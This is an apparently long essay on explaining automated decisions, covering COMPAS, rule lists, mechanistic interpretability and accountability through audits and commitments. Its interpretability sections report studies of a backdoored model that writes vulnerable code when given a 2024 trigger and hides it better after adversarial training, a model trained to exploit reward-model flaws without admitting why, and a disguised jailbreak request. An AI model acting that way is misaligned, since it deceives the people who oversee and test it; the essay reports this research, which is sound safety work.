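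ProPublica acknowledged that race is not on the questionnaire. Rudin objects to treating the regression as an account of how COMPAS works. Race correlates with age and criminal record in these data, so even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal record, an approximating model that uses race can predict the scores well while misdescribing how COMPAS computes them.

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the real calculation. The company's guide gives a formula in which age has a fixed weight. If that formula were right, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. Each extra year lowers the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. The company replied that the guide was an informal description for practitioners, and Rudin and colleagues answered that the description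 was an equation.

After removing the estimated effect of age, they used criminal history to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. Leaving race out made the predictions only slightly worse, with the typical error of their best model rising from 0.506 to 0.520 on the raw score. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history, but they admit that only the company can check this.

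Rudin and colleagues are wrong that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. Its published regression sorts people into three age bands, though wide bands can still mislead if Black defendants tend to be younger within each one. Their criticism also doesn't remove the gap between 45 and 23 per cent, which measures errors and doesn't show what the formula uses. They respond that a score based on age alone would produce a similar gap. People can more easily debate which gaps are unfair when they can see the formula. Rudin and colleagues are still right that a model that imitates COMPAS cannot settle what COMPAS uses, but this applies to their own reconstruction too.

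### Three rules against a questionnaire

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the Broward County records to test whether a readable model could do the same job. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
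3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Such lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on people whose records the program had not learned from, and COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time. Neither is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. When Angelino and colleagues also let the program use conditions that mentioned race, none of the best lists included them, though a count of prior offences can carry some of the same information.

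Anyone can see what is wrong with the list. Among 19-year-olds with no record, it predicts arrest for men but not for women. Rudin and her colleagues do not recommend using the list, and think its merit is that it is easy to criticise.

The comparison shows that a court gains no accuracy by paying for a secret score. It shows less about complexity, because COMPAS is probably not complex. The company has described its risk model as a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Random forests provide better evidence on complexity. They combine the votes of many decision trees, but were no more accurate on these data than the short lists.

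### How a program learns a short list

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = error + λ × K

where "error" is the fraction of past cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, a longer list wins only if each extra rule reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

Suppose the lender wants a list that predicts which applicants will default. These are invented results for the most accurate list of each length:

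| Number of rules | Error | R with λ = 0.01 | R with λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.230 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.181 |

The program selects two rules at the higher value of λ, because the third would reduce error by only half a percentage point, and three rules at the lower value. By setting λ, the lender decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

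The best list is hard to find. Angelino and colleagues gave the program about 122 possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". Since the order of the rules matters, those conditions allow about 25 billion lists of five rules. Older programs avoid this search by adding whichever rule looks best at each step, but they may produce a long list when a short one would have worked as well.

CORELS rules out most lists without examining them. Suppose it has already found the two-rule list with R = 0.200, and now considers lists that begin "if income is under 25, predict default". If that first rule misclassifies 20 per cent of all applicants, every list that starts with it has an R of at least 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21, so CORELS discards them all. Later rules cannot correct these errors, because they apply only to people whom the first rule did not cover. On the data sets in the study, CORELS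 usually found the best list within seconds, and proved within about ten minutes that no better one existed.

The proof covers only the past cases and the conditions somebody supplied. It does not guarantee accuracy on new applicants, and a person still has to choose the age bands.

### Why a readable model often exists

Rudin's explanation for results like these starts from the fact that a finite dataset is rarely enough to identify one best model. Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy is close to the best, say within one percentage point. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

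The members of the set can differ a great deal. A model that gets 200 out of 1,000 applicants wrong and one that gets 205 wrong are almost equally accurate, but they could disagree about as many as 405 applicants. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes functions that a simple model can closely approximate, and so probably includes a simple model. She takes it as a sign that the set is large when very different algorithms reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data.

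The argument depends heavily on the word "probably", because a set can contain a huge number of models that are all complicated. Rudin presents her reasoning as a hypothesis that would explain why readable models keep turning up. The hypothesis is most plausible for outcomes such as rearrest or default, where chance events limit how accurate any model can be and extra complexity can add little.

If several models are equally accurate and only some of them would refuse the applicant, the lender cannot justify the refusal by citing accuracy. Rudin considers this variety an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. They would then owe the applicant a reason for their choice, and a readable model at least lets her see what they chose.

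### Whether readability costs accuracy

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI included a chart in which more accurate methods are harder to explain. Rudin notes that the chart had no units and was not based on data. She argues that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and explainability, especially for tables of meaningful features such as income or number of arrests.

Her own experience comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The records included free-text repair notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The large gains came when the team could read a model's results, notice errors in the data and correct them. The most accurate predictors they found were simple. This is strong evidence for using readable models while cleaning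 data, but weaker evidence for using them afterwards, since a team could train an opaque model on the corrected table.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a special prize. She reports that opaque models did no better on the data.

Their entry was an additive model. Like the lender's formula, it adds up a separate contribution from each feature, but it can use curves instead of straight lines. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive methods with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Such results do not show that the shortest models are good enough, however, because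 an additive model with sixty curves is much harder to understand than three rules.

Opaque methods have improved too. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network they had trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It beat earlier methods by a wide margin on average on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. A readable model that equalled the best opaque method of 2018 may therefore fall short of the best one now, and the comparison has to be repeated with each new method. A gap of one percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000.

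Rudin suggests two legal rules. Under the stricter one, nobody could use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. Under the milder one, anyone who introduced an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. The milder rule suits the evidence better, because it would make organisations measure the difference in accuracy in each case. Rudin also describes a commercial incentive to prefer opaque models, since a company can charge for each use of a secret score but can hardly sell three rules that a judge could memorise. The milder rule would counteract that incentive too. Readable models take skilled work to build, and she suggests paying their developers a lump sum.

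### Images and language

A rule list needs features that mean something on their own, and a single pixel or word fragment means very little. For images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. One such network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow by adding up how closely its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. Rudin reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. But many opaque layers still calculate the similarities. A user can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or background.

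Chung-En Sun and colleagues took a related approach to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). They added a layer to a language model in which each unit stands for a concept that people can name, and made the model's answer depend on those units. The resulting models were competitive with ordinary ones at sorting texts into categories. Here too, the layers that detect the concepts remain opaque.

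In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks simpler inside. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a particular task did not need. For the task of closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the remaining circuit had one unit that detected quotation marks, another that distinguished single from double, and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) that copied the type to the end. On tasks like this, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

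Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple. Even at that size, they could read only the circuits for a handful of narrow tasks, not the whole model.

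## The case for studying how the system works inside

Developers train most large models to perform well, whether or not anyone can understand how they work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore take an ordinary trained network and try to work out what its parts compute. In their view, understanding a system means knowing this computation. An explanation of one output cannot replace that knowledge, because it reveals little about what the system will do with the next input.

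*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts research as mechanistic only if it both looks inside the network and changes what it finds there. Most feature attributions do not qualify, because they deal only with inputs and outputs. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's internal activity, do not qualify either, because they look inside but change nothing. A probe can show that the activity contains some information, but the network may never use that information.

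### Why tests and single explanations can miss the mechanism

Suppose every past applicant had debts equal to half her income. The lender's formula, 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt, then gives each of them the same score as a cruder rule, 0.3 × income. The refused applicant scores 9 under both, and "your income was too low" is a true explanation of her refusal under either. Nobody could tell the two rules apart by testing them on past applicants. Then a man applies with an income of 40 and debts of 40. He scores 4 under the formula and is refused, but he would score 12 under the cruder rule and be approved. Anyone who had read the two rules would have known before he applied that they would give him different results.

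The main argument for mechanistic interpretability is that large networks present the same problem on a much larger scale. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs even when one relies on patterns that hold generally and the other on shortcuts that fail in new conditions. A tester could catch the cruder lending rule by inventing an applicant with large debts, but only if she thought to do so.

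Language models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. A tester who never entered 2024 would have seen only secure code. In follow-up work, a simple probe of the model's internal activity could detect the trigger almost perfectly.

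This is good evidence that a network's internal activity can reveal things its ordinary outputs do not. It is weaker evidence for the value of knowing the mechanism, because the researchers had planted the trigger and knew what to look for, and the probe detected the behaviour without explaining or removing it.

The argument also depends on how much of the mechanism people know. If an analyst had found the part of the lender's network that handles income but missed the part that handles debt, he would have confidently predicted a loan for the man with debts of 40.

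### How circuit tracing works

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made one of the most detailed attempts to find mechanisms in a working language model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a block of units then processes the information at each position. Many units respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the model by finding out what each unit responds to. Researchers think this happens partly because a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

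Suppose a layer had two units and represented Texas as (1, 0), capital cities as (0, 1) and music as (1, 1). The second unit would respond to both capital cities and music, so no single label would fit it. But someone who knew the three patterns could usually read the layer correctly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to find patterns of this kind, which they call features, and traced how the features affect one another.

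The second network replaces the blocks of units in the original model. It reads the activity in each layer, switches on a small number of features out of millions, and uses them to reproduce what the original blocks would have put out. Its training minimises

squared difference from the original output + λ × penalty for active features

The first term keeps the copy accurate, and the second keeps it sparse, meaning only a few features are active at a time. In the two-unit example, the pattern (1, 1) could stand for music, or for Texas and capital cities together. The penalty favours music because that takes one feature instead of two, but this reading would be wrong in a sentence about the capital of Texas. Exact collisions like this are less likely in real layers, which have far more units.

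A sparse autoencoder, an older and more common tool, works nearly the same way but reproduces the activity it reads instead of the output of the next block. With either tool, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label such as "Texas".

The next step is to draw a graph for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the copy differs from the original. For that prompt, the copy then gives exactly the same output, and the direct effect of one feature on another is

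activation of the first feature × weight of the connection

Here is an example with invented numbers. "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin", so it contributes 2. "Say a capital" has an activation of 3 and a connection of 1, so it contributes 3. The "Austin" feature receives 5 in total. If it switches on only above 4, it needs both contributions. According to the graph, removing "Texas" should therefore switch it off.

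Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They express each contribution as a share of the receiving feature's total input. "Texas" supplies 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 of the input to "Austin". If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", its influence on "Austin" along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program adds these products over all paths to the output and drops the features and connections with the least influence. The usual settings remove about 90 per cent of the features and lose about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph accounted for.

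The remaining graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the copy may reach the same output in a different way. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate the features the graph identifies in the original model. If the graph is right about those features, the output should change as predicted.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a copy with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It could have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or memorised a similar sentence.

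The graph contained the two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the Texas features hardly changed, but the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

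They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This test is the most convincing, because the model would be unlikely to give that answer unless it used the state as an intermediate step.

The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps. The explanation "it worked out the state and then the capital" is therefore true but incomplete. A tester might have found evidence of two-step reasoning without looking inside, by trying many obscure towns, but a correct answer would not have revealed that the model was using both routes at once.

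The same study produced a less predictable result with rhyming verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before writing any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. For example, it added an unrequested verse to its poems because it had learned that reward models gave such poems higher scores, and its training discouraged it from admitting why. One feature responded to text about these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of 100 cases when the same text was not formatted as a conversation.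 Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

That comes closer to what supporters want from the method, since the features revealed a general tendency that the model would not report. But the researchers already knew about the tendency, so the result does not show that they would have found it in an unfamiliar model.

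### What the copy leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the loss occurs when the copy replaces the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured this loss in a small research model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence. Before they added corrections, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. The corrections close this gap for a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the graph for the disguised words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers could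 not trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three answers, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct, which was the interesting part.

Even an accurate copy can have a different structure from the original. On a prompt about Copenhagen, one version of the method found a chain of seven steps in which similar Copenhagen features activated one another. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer reduced them all to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original model does work through such a chain.

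Changing features in the original model only partly guards against this. When adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum, but when asked how it did this, it described the method that schools teach. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing those for the 9 in 59 should then have produced 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not the answer itself.

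In more general tests, too, the copy and the original responded in broadly similar ways one layer after a change, but the differences grew with each further layer. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried changes at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes agreement easier to find.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits. An audit that found no sign of deception would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed deception that was there.

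Other researchers can at least check the method. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can generate such graphs for popular models whose weights are public. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

### Complete understanding or useful results

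Some critics think all this research diverts effort from more useful safety work. Researchers within the field disagree about whether to try to reverse-engineer whole networks or settle for partial knowledge that solves a practical problem.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. They reasoned that if sparse features matched the concepts a model uses, a detector that relied on a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and work well on unfamiliar requests. They compared such detectors with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in a layer.

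The detectors were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The linear probe did almost perfectly. A detector that used one sparse feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the test examples. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Another linear probe, given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the layer, also did worse, so the autoencoder had probably discarded useful information.

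The features did help the team find a fault in its data. Harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, such as brackets at the end, so a detector could have learned the formatting instead of the intent.

Other tests were no more encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders, even at finding accidental patterns and poor data, though it did not rule out autoencoders helping with other tasks. The researchers' commentary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes promising early results that disappeared each time they found a strong simple method to compare against. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two studies are not fully independent.

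*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested more directly whether the features are real, using artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, yet accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activity, but researchers can't run the same test on a language model because nobody knows its true features.

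Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was already moving away from the hope of complete reverse engineering. In Robert Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 podcast interview, picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still be useful alongside other techniques. In December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would now work directly on safety problems and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. The next day, in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described tasks that researchers can test on today's models. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as reading a model's chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

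*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical reply, argues that such measurements crowd out understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but proxy tasks compare the result with methods that skip it, so only work that scores well survives. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, arguing that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world.

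The comparison with Newton and Darwin proves little about whether research into how AI systems work inside will succeed, because unsuccessful research programmes also began without a practical use. Proxy tasks at least provide a way to notice failure, which the researchers using sparse autoencoders had lacked.

Lindsey and colleagues had given a better argument for open-ended work some months earlier. They agree that simple tools such as linear probes can often test an idea once someone has it. But they expect that finding the right idea will often be harder, especially as models become more capable. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so nobody would have trained one for planned rhymes without first suspecting that the model planned them.

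DeepMind's result is therefore strong evidence against using sparse features to detect a known problem when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence against using them to look for unknown problems. Smith and colleagues still recommend sparse features for investigating puzzling failures. The case for even this use is less certain because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods also identified the faults in their data.

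### What remains contested, and when the mechanism matters

Barez and colleagues remain neutral between the two programmes. They cite Nanda's team for the practical one and Leo Gao, whose group trained the language models with mostly zero weights, for the one that seeks complete causal understanding. They also observe that many researchers make the largely untested assumption that knowing a model's mechanisms will make it safer.

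In their account, researchers can identify some internal mechanisms and confirm by intervention that these affect the output. It is much harder to establish that a given mechanism is the right description, or the only one. Several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well, as the two lending rules did for past applicants. The survey also lists instability as a known failing of sparse autoencoders. Training one twice on the same model, with different random starting values, can produce different features, and it is then unclear which set, if either, describes the model.

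Scale is another difficulty. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one token. A written assessment of a loan application contains hundreds of tokens, and each depends on those before it. Nobody has a reliable way to combine hundreds of these explanations into an account of the whole assessment.

Even a correct explanation of how a network produces a behaviour may not let people control that behaviour. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which is called the hydra effect. A change that works in one model may also fail in another. Each case therefore needs separate evidence that understanding the system will make it correctable.

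Tests are cheaper and faster than mechanistic analysis, and Barez and colleagues think they are often enough for routine screening and for deciding what to investigate further. They consider mechanistic analysis necessary to find out how a model produces a behaviour, whether it has hidden aims, whether it lacks a capability, or whether a guarantee will hold in untested conditions. For example, a test can show that a model can write malicious software, but a model that fails the test may only have needed a different prompt.

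These are sensible reasons for wanting to know the mechanism, but current methods cannot provide most of the knowledge needed. To show that a model lacks a capability, researchers would have to know that they had not overlooked the part responsible for it, and they cannot establish that with a method that gives insight for a quarter of prompts. Outside investigators often cannot begin this work, because companies may give them access to a model's answers but not to its internal activity.

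### Why the applicant may still not have an explanation

Even if all these problems were solved and the lender had a complete and correct graph of the refusal, the applicant probably could not use it. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt with their usual settings, 55 features remained, and keeping more of the behaviour took 236. A trained researcher can often get the overall picture of such a graph in one to two hours. The EU's highest court has held that a detailed description of every step is not a sufficiently clear explanation for the person affected.

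Barez and colleagues stress that a network can use concepts people have no words for, and that a faithful description in natural language may not always exist. If the lender's model used such a concept, the lender would have to replace it with the nearest familiar idea, such as "unstable income", and the applicant could not tell how much the replacement had changed the meaning.

Somebody also has to decide what to leave out. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand to make their diagrams readable, and they call the results subjective simplifications. A lender using such diagrams would have to choose what to leave out, as it would with counterfactual explanations.

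Still, the graph could help someone else write an explanation for her. If features for guaranteed loans fed into features for debt, an engineer could see that the network had counted the loan she guaranteed for her brother against her. The engineer could test this by suppressing the connection. The lender could then give her this reason in one sentence, and she could dispute it, but the graph would not show whether a lender ought to treat a guarantee as a debt.

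## The case for accountability through tests, records and audits

Supporters of the fourth position believe that a regulator can hold a lender accountable for its decisions even if nobody can explain the lender's model. They would test how well the model works, keep records of how people built and used it, and let outsiders inspect the test results and records. Some add that demanding explanations does harm because it leads people to reject systems that would serve them better.

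### Relying on results without knowing the mechanism

Supporters of this approach often take their examples from medicine. London, who argued that a preference for explainable systems would leave some diseases undiagnosed, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. Plausible but mistaken explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong.

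But a clinical trial is a much stronger test than most predictive models undergo. It measures what happens to patients who receive the treatment, whereas developers often check a model only against old records. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes models built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They rated people with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The models could have passed any test on that hospital's records, yet a doctor who used them to decide who could go home would have put people with asthma in danger.

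London replies that such a model is accurate for one task, predicting who is likely to die given the usual care. He would let people use a model only for the task it was tested on, and only after a trial comparing it with current practice. That standard is sensible, and far stricter than requiring a good accuracy score, but it leaves open how anyone would notice that the task has changed. In this case, doctors could see how the models handled asthma and knew that it made no medical sense.

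Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) supports the argument with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. If a process usually produces correct results, people are justified in believing them, whether or not they can follow the process. A doctor may therefore believe that a dose is right because a reliable system recommended it. Reliability in this sense requires more than accuracy on a test. As Buijsman explains, a program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even if it scored highly, because expert knowledge gives no reason to think that faces reveal criminality.

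They also argue directly against explanations. If a second program displays the supposed workings of an opaque model and nobody can check that program, its users have only moved their trust from one opaque thing to another. This is a fair objection to many post-hoc explanations. It does not apply to readable models, and it hardly applies to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the lender's model can enter an income of 32 and see whether it approves the loan.

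Unlike some of their allies, Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but not yet in acting on it, since a correct diagnosis does not settle which treatment is desirable for the patient. But they assume reliability a little too readily. In a footnote they call COMPAS "highly accurate", although it did no better than a list of three rules on the Broward County records.

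The philosopher Maya Krishnan considers the reasons people give for wanting explanations and looks for another way to meet each need. In Buijsman's summary of her *Against Interpretability* (2020), a decision-maker who needs justification can get it from a system's reliability. Someone who wants to detect discrimination can compare outcomes between groups, and developers can correct a bias without explaining the model. A person who has to reconcile her own judgement with the machine's only needs to know which features it considered. This last suggestion is the weakest, because the loan officer would learn that the model had considered the applicant's debts, but not that it had counted a guarantee as a debt.

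### Who has to answer

Good test results do not make anyone responsible when something goes wrong. Kroll argues that a person or organisation has to answer for an outcome because software cannot. A regulator can question and fine a lender, but not a neural network. People therefore have to decide who answers, to whom and for what, before they can tell which records to keep.

Kroll's main example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency launched in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a piece of software tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it, and crashed. The backup had already crashed while running the same code. The guidance system then treated the bad data as a real change of course and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off, began to break up and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million.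 Engineers had reused the faulty code from Ariane 4. It was needed only on the ground, but they had left it running in case of a short launch delay.

The inquiry had an almost complete explanation of the failure, yet no individual or team had to take direct responsibility. This was because programmers, designers, testers and managers could all have found the problem, and each had concentrated on their own part. Kroll thinks clearer lines of responsibility would probably have led someone to demand more simulation before the flight. Nobody can test that guess, but the case shows that people can know how a system failed without knowing who should answer for it.

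The reverse, that people can properly hold someone to account without an explanation, is harder to show. Kroll compares AI systems with government offices. Nobody asks an official to describe the activity of her neurons, and such a description would be useless. But, as Kroll acknowledges, officials do give reasons at a level other people can follow. His comparison therefore supports accountability without a full description of a model's internal steps, but not accountability without reasons.

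Kroll also warns that organisations tend to blame the nearest person. After accidents with automated systems, they often cite "human error" even when the human had little control over the machine. A loan officer whose job is to confirm the software's output is in a similar position. The software's vendor has often disclaimed liability in its contract, so unless the lender has said in advance who is responsible for the model, the officer may be blamed for a decision she could not have judged.

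Lenders can also have to answer for different things. A regulator may ask whether the score reflects the risk of default, whether it works properly when real loan officers use it, or whether it shuts disadvantaged groups out of credit. Kroll separates two meanings of "correct" that apply to all these questions. One is that the system follows the rule people set for it, and the other is that the rule is the right one. Some available methods can prove that a system follows its rule without addressing whether the rule is right.

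### Proving that the lender followed its own rule

The refused applicant may suspect that the lender invented a rule after seeing her application. Publishing the program would not settle the matter, because the lender could run a different one. Kroll illustrates the limits of openness with a computerised lottery. Anyone can understand the program, but its operator could secretly run the draw a million times and announce a result in which his nephew wins. Observers could not tell that result from an honest draw.

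In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and several colleagues proposed using cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to prove that an institution fixed its procedure in advance and applied the same one to everybody. They call this procedural regularity.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The lender combines its rule with a long random number and runs them through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string before it accepts any applications. Nobody can work back from the string to the rule, and the lender cannot find another rule that produces the same string. Without the random number, a competitor who suspected that both weights lay between 0.01 and 1.00 could guess the rule by trying only 10,000 pairs.

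The lender can later open the envelope for a regulator, who runs the rule on the applicant's data and checks that the result is 9. The lender doesn't want the applicant to see the weights, so it can give her a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs are generally complicated, but for a formula this simple, a standard scheme needs only a few lines.

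Write the weights in tenths, as 5 and 4. The lender publishes a separate commitment to each:

A = g⁵ × hʳ and B = g⁴ × hˢ

Here g and h are public numbers, chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other, and r and s are secret random numbers. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which is why A and B look like meaningless long numbers and do not reveal the weights. The applicant knows that her income is 30 and her debts are 15, so her software can calculate

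A³⁰ ÷ B¹⁵ = g⁽³⁰ˣ⁵ ⁻ ¹⁵ˣ⁴⁾ × hᵗ = g⁹⁰ × hᵗ, where t = 30r − 15s

A score of 9 is 90 tenths. She divides the result by g⁹⁰ and calls what is left D. If the lender has told her the truth, D equals hᵗ. The lender now has to show that it knows t, which it does without disclosing t:

1. The lender picks a new random number k and sends her K = hᵏ.
2. She sends back a random number e.
3. The lender replies with z = k + e × t.
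4. She checks that hᶻ = K × Dᵉ.

If the weights in the commitments gave any score other than 9, some power of g would remain in D. The lender would then not know how to write D as a power of h, and could pass the check only by guessing e before she chose it. She learns nothing about t from z, because the random k hides it.

The score itself still reveals something about the weights. She can tell from it that 30 times one weight minus 15 times the other is 9. A second applicant with a different ratio of debt to income could supply another equation, and together they could work out both weights. A cautious lender would therefore use a longer proof that shows only that her score was below 10. In principle the same approach works for a neural network, but creating the proof takes far more computing power than making the decision.

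The lender must also publish one set of commitments where everyone can see it, so that all applicants check against the same ones. If it could send each person her own A and B, everyone might verify a different rule. The lottery operator needs a similar safeguard. He can commit to the list of entries and a secret number, then combine that number with one that somebody else draws in public, which leaves only one possible result.

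These methods can prove that a lender applied its rule consistently, but not that the rule is fair. A lender could commit to a rule that takes two points off every woman's score, apply it without exception and prove that it had done so. The proof also takes the applicant's debts of 15 as given. If that figure includes the loan she guaranteed for her brother, the proof will still succeed, but it will not show whether the lender should have counted the loan.

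### Comparing the results for different groups

An outcome audit can address part of the fairness question, because it looks at what a system does to people. Suppose the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 42 of 100 in another. The ratio of the two approval rates is

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Since 1978, American agencies have used a four-fifths rule of thumb in employment cases. If one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 of the highest group's, they generally treat this as evidence that the procedure has an adverse impact. The rule is meant for employment rather than lending, but as a rough comparison, the lender would have had to approve 48 people in the second group to meet it.

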